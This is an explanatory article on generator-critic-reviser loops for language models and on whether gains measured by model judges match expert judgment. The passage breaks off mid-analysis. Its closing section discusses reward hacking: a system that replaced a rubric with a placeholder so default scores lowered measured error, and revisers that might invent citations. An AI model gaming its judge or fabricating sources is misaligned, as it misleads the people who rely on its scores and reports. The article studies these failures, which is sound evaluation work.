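# Multi-agent critique and refinement of language-model responses, and whether the gains survive blind expert review

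## How a generator, a critic and a reviser work together

Multi-agent critique and refinement is a family of methods for getting better answers from large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer splits the work among three roles. A *generator* writes a first draft, a *critic* lists the draft's faults, and a *reviser* rewrites the draft using that list. The last two steps can repeat. Each "agent" is usually just a call to a language model with its own instructions (its *prompt*), and one model can fill all three roles. The usual baseline is the *single-pass answer*, which the generator produces in one attempt with no critique or revision, as it would for an ordinary query.

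The pattern is now common. Microsoft offers it to office workers in its Critique feature, where GPT drafts a research report and Claude reviews it. Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has an explicit generator, verifier and reviser, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits it with moving such systems from olympiad problems to research-level mathematics. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses critiques and revisions as training data.

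Developers generally report that revised answers score higher than single-pass ones, but there is much less agreement about why. The critic may find real faults that the reviser then fixes. But another language model often does the scoring, so repeated revision may only move answers toward what that model scores highly. The criticism itself may also matter little, and any method with the same extra computation, or the same access to outside sources, may do as well.

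### The loop

Write $x$ for the user's question, $y_t$ for the answer after $t$ rounds of revision, and $c_t$ for the critique of that answer. Starting from $t = 0$, the loop runs like this:

1. The generator produces a draft $y_0$ from $x$.
2. The critic produces a critique $c_t$ from $x$ and $y_t$.
3. If the stopping rule holds, the loop ends and returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the reviser produces a candidate $\tilde{y}_{t+1}$ from $x$, $y_t$ and $c_t$.
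5. In the simplest designs the candidate always becomes $y_{t+1}$. In others it does so only if it beats $y_t$ on some check, and if it fails, $y_{t+1} = y_t$.
6. Add one to $t$ and go back to step 2.

This is close to the algorithm in *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system of this kind. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement comes from passing more text through the same model.

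The loop stops either after a fixed number of rounds or when the program running it reads a verdict in the critique that the answer is good enough. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of how to allocate computation at answering time, ran Self-Refine with the critic deciding when to stop. The critic often accepted the first draft, and on most questions the loop ended after a single critique. On those questions the "refined" answer is the single-pass answer, so any average gain has to come from the rest. A fixed number of rounds avoids this but requires a revision even when there may be nothing to revise. Some loops can base the decision on a more objective check than a model's opinion, such as a test suite that the generated code either passes or fails.

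Step 5 guards against revisions that make the response worse. *HERO* (2026), a system for writing programs, applies two tests. The controller first runs the revised program and rejects it if it fails the available checks. The model then compares the old and new versions against the evidence from those runs, and the revision is kept only if the evidence supports the changes. Self-Refine uses a looser version for one of its tasks, inventing acronyms for titles. The critic scores every attempt on qualities such as ease of pronunciation and relation to the title, and the loop returns the attempt with the highest score. In one example, four successive attempts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so a loop that stopped after the third and returned the latest version would have discarded a higher-scoring one.

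If the score is noisy, a keep-if-better step will sometimes keep a version that scored higher only by chance, and that score will overstate the improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in systems that edit their own artifacts and keep the edits that score higher on a set of test items. When the loop reused the same 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on new items. With 256 items, the difference fell to between 1 and 5 points. In a critique loop, the score may be one model's opinion of one answer, which is unlikely to be less noisy.

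Three other methods use extra model calls on one question. In majority voting, commonly called self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer becomes the final one (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*). In best-of-*n* sampling, the generator writes *n* complete answers and a scorer picks one, with no rewriting. In debate, several model instances answer, read one another's answers and argue over several rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls voting and best-of-*n* parallel scaling, since no attempt depends on another. Critique and revision is sequential because each version starts from the one before it.

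Some systems combine critique and revision with features of debate. In *LLM Review* (2026), a system for creative writing, several agents each draft a story and comment on the others' drafts, as in a debate. Each agent then revises its own story without seeing the others' revisions, to keep the stories from converging.

### One answer through two rounds

*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its system with a conversation about a historic house in Vermont. The paper's fact sheet dates the Galusha House to 1790 and the start of Jonas Galusha's governorship to 1809. To see what can happen inside the loop, suppose a user asks for both dates and the draft contains one planted error. The critiques below are invented, and the second round has two alternative versions.

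| Stage | Critique | Answer that results |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | none | The Galusha House was built in 1650. Jonas Galusha first became governor of Vermont in 1809. |
| Round 1, useful critique | The construction date is wrong. The fact sheet gives 1790. | The Galusha House was built in 1790. Jonas Galusha first became governor of Vermont in 1809. |
| Round 2, mistaken critique | Galusha became governor in 1823, not 1809. | The Galusha House was built in 1790. Jonas Galusha first became governor of Vermont in 1823. |
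| Round 2, cosmetic critique | The answer is abrupt. Add some warmth and context. | What a fascinating piece of Vermont history! The Galusha House dates from 1790, and Jonas Galusha first became governor of the state in 1809. |

The first critique locates the error, explains it and gives the correction, so the reviser only has to change one number. The answer is then correct and the loop should stop, but a loop with a fixed number of rounds will produce another critique anyway. The mistaken critique is a *false rejection*, a verdict that a correct answer is wrong, and a reviser that follows it introduces a new error. The cosmetic critique leaves the facts unchanged, so the revision is no more useful to someone who wanted two dates, but a judge that favors friendly, fuller answers might well give this version the highest score of the four.

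For questions with right or wrong answers, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts the answers that revision changes from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong, and reports whether the changes help on balance. The cosmetic revision above would not change either count. Essays, reports and advice have no such counts, and cosmetic changes can affect their scores.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) grades the critique itself on whether it addresses the most important problems, is faithful to the prompt and the draft, and covers the main weaknesses. A critique that invents a problem fails on faithfulness, and a cosmetic one is weak on priority.

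A critique can identify a fault correctly and still lead to a bad repair. In the original illustration by Jeong and colleagues, a single refining model changes the wrong date of 1650 to 1890, which is also wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases, from code optimisation and mathematics, in which Self-Refine had failed to improve the draft. In this small sample, most failures came from the critique, which suggested an inappropriate fix in 61% of cases and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The reviser mishandled good advice in only 6%.

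### Choices that separate one pipeline from another

The most basic choice is whether a model should judge its own work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists three sources of feedback: the same model with a different prompt, a different model, or a tool that gives a definite result, such as a calculator or a test suite. A March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, about building websites and applications with Claude, gives a practical reason for separating the roles. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when a human could see that it was mediocre. A separate critic was also lenient, but the post's author found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The author still had to read the critic's logs and rewrite its prompt several times before the grades seemed reasonable, so the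 critic partly reflects one person's taste.

A developer can also use several specialised critics. MARA, a system by Jeong and colleagues, has one agent for facts, one for fit with the user's profile and one for coherence with the conversation. Each agent reviews and rewrites in one step, and a planner chooses which agents to call and in what order. On FoCus, a set of conversations that need both facts and personalisation, a model judge gave MARA about 74 out of 100, against 67.5 for a single refiner told to cover all three aspects. However, MARA's fact agent ran on a newer and stronger model than the other agents, and MARA scored 68.8 when every agent used the same model. If the single refiner also ran on the older model, as the baselines did, most of MARA's advantage came from the stronger model rather than the division of labour.

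The simplest form of critique is free comments. A *rubric*, or list of criteria, makes critiques more uniform and gives the loop a number to act on. *CriticGen* (2026) writes a new rubric for each question and answer and uses it for both the critique and the revision. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) estimates on a scale of 0 to 100 how likely a reputable journal would be to accept the draft, and any draft below a threshold, typically 85, goes back to the writer. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), the critic classifies each problem in a proof as either a critical error, which breaks the chain of logic, or a justification gap. The critic's prompt also forbids it to repair anything, which keeps its job separate from the reviser's.

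Rubrics have unintended effects on the output. The Anthropic post reports that a phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the designs toward one look. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the author regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

Systems differ in how much they let the reviser change. Some prompts just ask for a better answer. At the other extreme, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses an edit-only mode in which the reviser may make only the changes the critique calls for, and may not correct other errors. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, tried a similar restriction to localised edits. Such limits protect good text from needless rewriting. They also make it easier to tell whether the critique helped. If the reviser is free to rewrite everything, the second version may be better only because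 the model has had another attempt at the question. Under edit-only rules, any improvement has to come from changes the critique called for.

Designers also choose what each role receives as input. In Self-Refine, the reviser gets every earlier draft and critique so that it can avoid repeating mistakes, while the critic gets only the question and the current draft. A critic might do better without the conversation that produced the draft, since that conversation contains all the reasoning in the draft's favour. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. The measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. A review in a fresh session, with only the finished text, scored 28.6%. A second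 review in the original session scored 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the gap between that and the fresh session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session over a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be checked. The study therefore supports not asking for a second review in the same conversation, but leaves open whether a fresh session beats asking once. Reviews in every condition caught fewer than three in ten of the planted errors.

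Finally, a developer decides whether any role gets tools or sources. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that language-model critics can help only as far as they are accurate and consistent. The obvious remedy is to give them something to check against. The critic in the Anthropic system opened the web page in a browser and clicked through it. The reviser in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* could make up to ten web searches per revision. *Artificial Organisations* instead withholds the source documents from the critic, so that it has to assess the draft as written. In the example of the house in Vermont, a critic with the fact sheet can correct 1650, where it might otherwise only suspect the date. But outside information also makes it harder to interpret any comparison with a single-pass answer from a generator that never had the fact sheet.

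### Self-Refine

Most later work takes Self-Refine as its starting point or baseline. Madaan and colleagues used one model as generator, critic and reviser, without additional training, and guided it with a few worked examples in each prompt. They wanted each critique to be specific, identifying the phrase to change, and actionable, proposing a concrete change. The loop ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over single-pass answers from the same model.

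| Task | What the score measures | Single pass | Self-Refine | Human comparison reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Model's preference | 3.8 | 36.2 | Yes |
| Replying in a dialogue | Model's preference | 25.4 | 74.6 | Yes |
| Inventing an acronym | Model's preference | 30.4 | 56.0 | Yes |
| Making code readable | Variables that a model counts as well named, % | 27.4 | 56.2 | No |
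| Making code faster | Programs optimised, % | 27.3 | 36.0 | No |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered, % | 15.0 | 45.0 | No |
| School mathematics | Problems solved, % | 92.9 | 93.1 | No |

The gains varied widely by task. Mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, hardly improved, because ChatGPT's critique was some form of "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When the researchers let the loop revise only wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, having gained none before. Speeding up code, which also has an objective measure, improved by a moderate 8.7 points with GPT-4. Some of the largest gains were on tasks scored by a model's preference. The clearest exception was covering the required concepts, which improved by 30 points on a mechanical count. In that task, a critic can find faults by going down a list.

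The methods section of the Self-Refine paper promises human comparisons for four tasks, but the appendix reports them for only three: sentiment reversal, acronyms and dialogue. The fourth, code readability, has only automatic measures, although the paper's summary gives the impression that people preferred the refined answers on every task. The researchers judged 150 examples per task themselves, without knowing which method had produced which answer. They preferred the refined answer in 75% of the sentiment pairs and the single-pass answer in 21%. The split was 45% to 12% for acronyms and 48% to 20% for dialogue, and the remaining pairs were ties.

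People did prefer the loop's outputs in all three tasks, but the tasks were restaurant reviews, acronyms and small talk, which require little expert knowledge. Hiding the labels also may not have fully blinded the comparison, since the refined dialogue replies were generally more elaborate, and someone who had built the system could probably have guessed which were which.

The critique's contribution varied by task. With ChatGPT on sentiment reversal, generic critiques lowered the score from 43.2 to 31.2, and revision without any critique lowered it to zero. On code optimisation, the score fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic critiques and to 24.8 with none. Another test compared one Self-Refine answer with four separate single-pass answers from ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined answer to all four.

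### Judge gain and expert gain

Self-Refine's results mix two kinds of evidence that later work often runs together, so it helps to have separate names for them. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares finished answers for an evaluation. It is distinct from the critic, which works inside the loop and whose output the reviser reads, although the same underlying model can do both jobs. Let $J(x, y)$ be the model judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $E(x, y)$ be the score from people qualified in the subject. With $y_0$ as the single-pass answer and $y_T$ as the final revised one, averaged over the questions in a test,

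$$\text{judge gain} = \operatorname{mean}\,[\,J(x, y_T) - J(x, y_0)\,], \qquad \text{expert gain} = \operatorname{mean}\,[\,E(x, y_T) - E(x, y_0)\,].$$

If the judge picks a winner from each pair instead of giving marks, the gain is the share of pairs in which the revised answer wins minus the share in which it loses. On Self-Refine's dialogue task, with GPT-4 as the generator, the judge gain was roughly 49 points (74.6 − 25.4). Human annotators who compared 100 of the replies preferred the revised one in 54% of cases and the original in 16%, a gain of 38 points. Neither this result nor the ratings by the eight fluent English speakers who evaluated MARA measure an expert gain. A qualified reviewer for an answer about drug interactions or contract law is a pharmacist or a lawyer, who can recognise a confident error that reads well.

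In *blind expert review*, the experts do not know which system or version produced each answer. Without blinding, a reviewer who expects revision to help can find improvements because they are looking for them. Blinding removes the label, but other clues can remain, as with the more elaborate dialogue replies.

The question is whether a positive judge gain comes with a positive expert gain, and how large the expert gain is. The size matters because the loop is expensive. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to its full system of planner, generator and critic, and the full system cost more than 20 times as much.

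## The case that a separate critic improves answers

The simplest explanation for a judge gain is that the revised answers really are better, because the critic found faults and the reviser fixed them. Most people who build these pipelines hold some version of this view, and they often compare the loop to the way people already check written work. Newspapers employ editors, and journals send papers out to reviewers. The argument rests on three premises:

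1. Faults are easier to find than to avoid.
2. A separate critic finds faults that the generator misses.
3. The reviser can act on what the critic finds.

The argument for a separate critic runs roughly as follows. A generator writing a long research report has to choose sources, get each fact right, cover the whole question and stay readable, all in one pass. It also writes in order, so a mistaken assumption in the second paragraph can shape everything after it. A critic has the finished text and can check one claim at a time, for instance by opening a cited page to see whether it supports the sentence. A model that has just reached a conclusion is poorly placed to question it, whereas a different model hasn't followed the same reasoning and, because it was trained differently, should make different mistakes. Once the critic has identified a wrong date or a missing section, fixing the text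 takes much less work than answering the original question.

If all of this is right, experts as well as judges should prefer the revised answers. But the premises can fail separately. For example, a critic that finds every fault in a draft is of little use if the reviser cannot fix them.

### Microsoft's test on research reports

Microsoft's Critique feature applies this reasoning in Researcher, the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent that searches the web and a company's files and then writes a report. With Critique, GPT does the research and writing, and Claude then reviews the report for accuracy, completeness and what Microsoft (2026) calls "citation integrity".

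gauravanand (2026), the employee who announced the feature, writes in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* that the reviewer checks that the sources are reputable and suit the subject, that the report covers what the user asked for, and that each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. The reviewer then writes an improved report itself, so one model is both critic and reviser. The aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but the announcement doesn't mention a limit on how much of the draft the reviewer may rewrite.

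Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark that researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and at universities had published a month earlier. Its 100 research tasks are based on anonymised patterns of real use and span ten domains, including medicine, law and technology. A model judge uses each task's own rubric to grade the report on factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations. Microsoft ran every task five times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge.

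Critique scored 7.0 points higher (standard error 1.9) than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark paper. Microsoft gives the relative improvement as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of the critic's effect because the two products differ in their models, search tools and prompts, and Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the paper instead of running that system again.

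The comparison with Microsoft's own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique scored 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy, all with p-values below 0.0001. It scored higher in every domain, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two of the ten: academic questions and "needle in a haystack" questions. With an average of ten tasks per domain, a real effect could easily fall short of significance in one or two of them. Citations also improved, which gauravanand attributes mainly to better use of sources the system already had rather than to finding more. If that is right, the reviewer did more than supply extra search results.

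The gain in factual accuracy was the smallest of the three. This is a little surprising if the critic helps mainly by catching errors, although the four dimensions may not have had equal room for improvement.

One of several weaknesses in the test as evidence for the critic is that the judge came from the same family as the generator. Model judges can show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour text from themselves or from related models, which could have inflated Critique's lead over Perplexity's Claude-based system. In the comparison with single-model Researcher, the direction of any bias is harder to predict because the final text in Critique comes from Claude. If the baseline ran on GPT, self-preference would have favoured the baseline. The announcement defends the choice of GPT-5.2 on the grounds that it was the strictest of the three judges in the benchmark paper, but a judge that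 gives low scores overall can still favour one system over another.

A bigger problem is that the reviewer's instructions overlap with the benchmark's criteria. The reviewer looks for completeness, reliable sources and well-supported claims, and DRACO awards points for breadth, accuracy and citations. A reviewer with those instructions would probably raise the score whether or not the changes mattered to someone using the report. Checking citations is sensible, and a specialist might ask for it too. But only specialists can confirm whether they value the changes, and the announcement contains no expert ratings.

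Microsoft did not report how GPT does when it reviews its own draft, how Claude does when it writes the whole report, or how many tokens each version used. So there is good evidence that adding a second model raised the judge's scores, but much weaker evidence that separating the writer from the critic caused the increase.

### Are faults easier to find than to avoid?

Some parts of an answer are clearly easier to check than to write. A reader can check in seconds that a link works or that a quotation appears in its source, while a writer has to get every link and quotation right. The same is true of covering a list of required concepts, a task on which Self-Refine did well by a mechanical count.

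Omissions are harder to catch than errors in the text, because nothing marks the place where a missing argument should have been. A critic can detect the gap only if it has already worked out roughly what a full answer contains, which is much of the generator's work. The same is true when an answer takes the wrong approach from the start or accepts a false assumption in the question. Song's experiment with planted errors showed that even faults on the page can be hard to detect.

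The task also gets harder as the answer improves. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a loop built to improve training data. A single model critiques an answer and rewrites it, then compares the old and new versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. The loop repeats for up to ten rounds, but stops and returns the old version if the model doesn't prefer the new one.

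To test how reliable these comparisons were, the researchers had the model judge each pair of neighbouring versions ten more times, in random order. When it compared the original answer with the first revision, the model agreed with its earlier verdict every time. Within four rounds, agreement fell to 80%. When it compared the final answer with the revision it had rejected, agreement was close to 50%, about chance. Some of this follows from the design, since the loop is most likely to stop when two versions are about equally good. Still, the model could easily tell a poor answer from a better one but had much more trouble once the answer was already decent. A critic that has trouble telling which version is better is unlikely to give reliable advice about what to change next.

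The case for a separate critic looks strong for weak drafts with local, checkable faults. It is much less certain for good drafts whose remaining problems are gaps or errors of judgment, which are probably what a specialist would care about most in an answer from a current model.

### Does a separate critic find what the generator misses?

*The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a separate critic improves answers. It tried two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each as generator and as reviewer over several rounds, with the generator revising its own answers. GPT-4o then compared the results with single-pass answers on 500 prompts.

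| Generator and reviser | Reviewer | Wins against Llama alone, % | Wins against Gemma alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 33.4 |
| Llama | Llama | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama | Gemma | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama | Both | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemma | None | 66.6 | – |
| Gemma | Gemma | 64.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemma | Llama | 61.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma | Both | 67.6 | 52.4 |

The best combination, with Llama as the generator and Gemma as the reviewer, won 71.8% of comparisons with Llama alone and 73.8% with Gemma alone. Arif and colleagues suggest that using two different models reduces the biases of each, but most of the improvement against Gemma came without a second model. Llama alone won only 33.4% of comparisons with Gemma, and revising in response to its own comments raised that to 65.6%. Gemma's comments added another 8 points.

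The benefit disappeared when the roles were reversed and Gemma revised in response to Llama's comments. Gemma's revisions won 47.8% of comparisons with its single-pass answers, which is indistinguishable from an even split because the standard error on 500 prompts is about 2 points. Llama did slightly worse with comments from both models than with Gemma's alone. GPT-4o rated Gemma the stronger model, so a critic may need to be at least as capable as the generator. However, Llama's large gain from its own comments does not fit that explanation well, and may have more to do with what GPT-4o liked in Llama's revisions. GPT-4o's agreement with people on three sets of human judgments ranged from 0.33 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

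Both models are very weak by current standards. For recent models, the best evidence about critique quality comes from academic peer review, where researchers can compare a model's criticisms with those of qualified people.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human reviewers who had unusually good reasons to do the job well. The study used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Claude reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews in pairs. To control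 for the effect of order, it judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Claude's search-assisted reviews won all 132 pairs that had a consistent result.

The blind human comparison in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) is more relevant here. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair, and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments. If the judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%, so even this small sample points to a clear preference. GPT-5.5 also still favoured the AI reviews when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when the researchers had the human reviews rewritten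 in an AI's style, so length and polish are unlikely to explain the whole result.

An editor can recognise a thorough and constructive review, but may not be able to tell whether its criticisms are correct. The editors had not read the manuscripts (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and that nearly all the papers were quantitative. Even so, he uses language models to review his own drafts and thinks they are excellent at it.

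King and Worthington partly addressed the problem with a separate audit, which checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. Claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the reviews Claude wrote without tools, and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, so it would detect misreadings of the paper but could miss mistakes about the wider field.

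This is strong evidence that a current model can write a better critique than a typical paid expert, at least when a former editor is judging critiques of a social science paper. It doesn't show that the model finds everything an expert would. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as the human reviewers agreed with one another. But even all eight reviews combined missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

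The two results are compatible, because a review can be better overall than an expert's while leaving out something the expert noticed. King and Worthington asked which of two reviews was better overall, while Wei and colleagues asked how much of what people noticed the models also noticed. The 33–47% figure shows that some things people consistently notice are hard to get from any combination of current models. But Wei and colleagues' main measure gives the models no credit for problems that only the models found, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), and it treats the human reviews as the standard without establishing that each criticism in them was correct. Human reviewers also miss many of one another's points. The figure is therefore not an error rate, and it does not show that the models were worse reviewers than people.

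The pooled result is also bad news for the idea that different models have different blind spots. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. A simple formula shows how correlation can shrink a panel so much. Suppose that $n$ reviewers are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. Their average score is then as accurate as the average of

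$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.6. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would never take it above 3.3. This is only an illustration, because Wei and colleagues measured the panel against human reviewers, whose own errors are not independent either. But it explains why a developer may get little from adding a fifth or sixth critic.

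A pipeline usually has just one critic, so it matters whether that critic shares the generator's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. A critic that shares the generator's wrong answer would probably approve it. In the other 40% of cases, the critic would object, but its correction would also be wrong. Models with the same provider or architecture had more errors in common, which supports choosing a critic from a different company. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Developers who pair two leading models,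 as Microsoft did, may therefore get less independence than they expect.

Wei and colleagues tried six ways to make their panel more independent, including more varied models, prompts that highlighted the weaknesses the models had missed, and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores. Letting the models read one another's reviews made their ratings more alike but did not bring them closer to the human ratings.

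These studies give more evidence about which real faults critics miss than about how many of their complaints are mistaken, because the second question is harder to settle. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a benchmark that plants errors in real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three model judges decided whether each review had found a planted error, and they agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel, with one different model, decided whether the problems that reviewers raised in clean copies of the papers were genuine. Its correlations were much lower, at 0.32 to 0.58. A reviser has no list of known errors, so it is often unclear whether a complaint identifies a real problem.

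### Can the reviser act on the critique?

When Cayir and colleagues ran their loop without the comparison step, so that every revision replaced the previous version, later revisions were often worse than earlier ones. The fifth revision beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, versus 81% with the comparison step. When GPT-4 judged the two designs against each other, its choices were evenly split for loops of one or two rounds, but as the number of rounds grew, it chose the loop with the comparison step more often, in up to 72.5% of cases. Since both designs used the same model and criteria, the advantage came from discarding bad revisions. The result supports adding a check after the reviser, but it also shows that critiques alone were not enough to keep the answers improving.

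Refine-n-Judge's other results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the best of ten separate attempts by the same model in 98.4% of comparisons, although the loop ran for only 3.4 rounds on average. Against one-shot answers on three sets of open-ended questions, it won 85% to 89% of comparisons. On the one task with a mechanical check, giving the correct acronym for a title, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.2%. The preference rates can't be compared directly with this gain in accuracy. A judge may prefer nearly every revised answer because each is slightly better, or because it favors some feature that revision tends to add.

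One reason a good critique can lead to a poor revision is that identifying a problem does not always show how to solve it. If a critic correctly points out that a claim has no source, the reviser needs to find one. Without a search tool, it can only delete the claim, hedge it, or dishonestly invent a citation. Similarly, a critic may be right that a proof does not establish step four, yet leave the reviser with the same mathematical problem the generator failed to solve.

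Fixing one flaw can also create another. A reviser that adds a missing consideration to a legal memo may bury the conclusion, or leave in place a recommendation that no longer follows from the analysis. The critic reviewed the draft before this revision, so its critique could not identify these new problems.

Finally, the reviser has to decide which complaints to follow. Suppose that a draft has $F$ faults and the critic finds a share $r$ of them, of which the reviser repairs a share $q$. The critic also makes $m$ mistaken complaints, and a share $b$ of those lead the reviser to introduce a new fault. One round then removes, on balance,

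$$F r q - m b$$

faults. Finding more faults raises $r$, but a critic usually does this by complaining more, which raises $m$ as well.

This trade-off can be steep. CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool from Carnegie Mellon University, made an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper, with a precision of 95.5%, when its developers tested it on their benchmark of 78 papers. A rival tool, OpenAIReview, averaged 18.6 on the same benchmark, with a precision of 57.6%. Per paper, that is roughly 4.5 good criticisms and 0.2 bad ones from CMU Paper Reviewer, and 10.7 good and 7.9 bad from OpenAIReview.

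Which list is better depends on the reviser. The short list is better if following a bad criticism harms the answer as often as following a sound one improves it, but the long list is better if the reviser can recognise and ignore even a quarter of the bad criticisms. A developer who measures only critique quality could therefore choose the wrong critic for the reviser. This comparison treats all criticisms as equally important, and some of the bad ones may be trivial or poorly supported rather than false.

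Authors filter peer reviews this way all the time. They know their data, can see when a reviewer has misunderstood, and can refuse to make a change. King and Worthington's proposals for journals preserve this freedom. Under one of them, authors would submit an AI review with their paper, plus a letter explaining where they disagree with it. Many reviser prompts contain only an instruction to address the feedback, with no option to refuse. A model given that option may still lack the knowledge to use it well, particularly if it made the original mistake.

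King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Microsoft evaluated the final reports but did not separately assess whether Claude's criticisms were correct or which of them led to the improvements. A direct test of the whole argument would have specialists check the critique, trace how each criticism changed the answer, and compare the two versions without knowing which came first.

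## The case that the loop learns to please its judge

A revised answer can also score higher because the loop has tailored it to what the judge scores highly. Sceptics of critique pipelines call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without raising the quality it should reflect. Researchers know the problem best from training, where developers adjust a model's parameters to raise a score. A critique loop does not change the parameters, but the sceptics argue that reward hacking can also happen within one conversation.

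The argument starts from the fact that a judge's score is an imperfect measure of quality. The judge rewards some things an expert would not and misses some faults an expert would object to. Each round of revision optimizes for that score, or something close to it, because the reviser follows the critic's feedback. Some of the changes are real improvements, but these tend to be harder to make. A reviser with no new information may be unable to repair a weak argument, though it can always add a thoughtful closing sentence, which raises the score if the critic favors it. Over several rounds, the score can therefore rise while quality stays the same or falls.

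A loop can learn to please its judge without any model intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rated software from 1 to 5 and another kept rewriting the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing score. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference average than the original mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder.

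The argument is most direct when the critic also provides the final score. If a different model judges, the reviser never receives the score it is supposedly optimizing for. The critic's feedback can still push responses somewhat toward what the judge rewards, either because the two use similar criteria, as in Microsoft's test, or because language models tend to rate the same qualities highly.

### How much of a higher score is quality?

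Some simple arithmetic shows how a judge gain and an expert gain can come apart. Suppose that the judge's score is the sum of two parts,

$$J = Q + A,$$

where $Q$ is the quality an expert would see and $A$ is appeal to the judge, meaning everything else that moves the score, such as a confident tone. Across different drafts of the same answer, let $Q$ and $A$ be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

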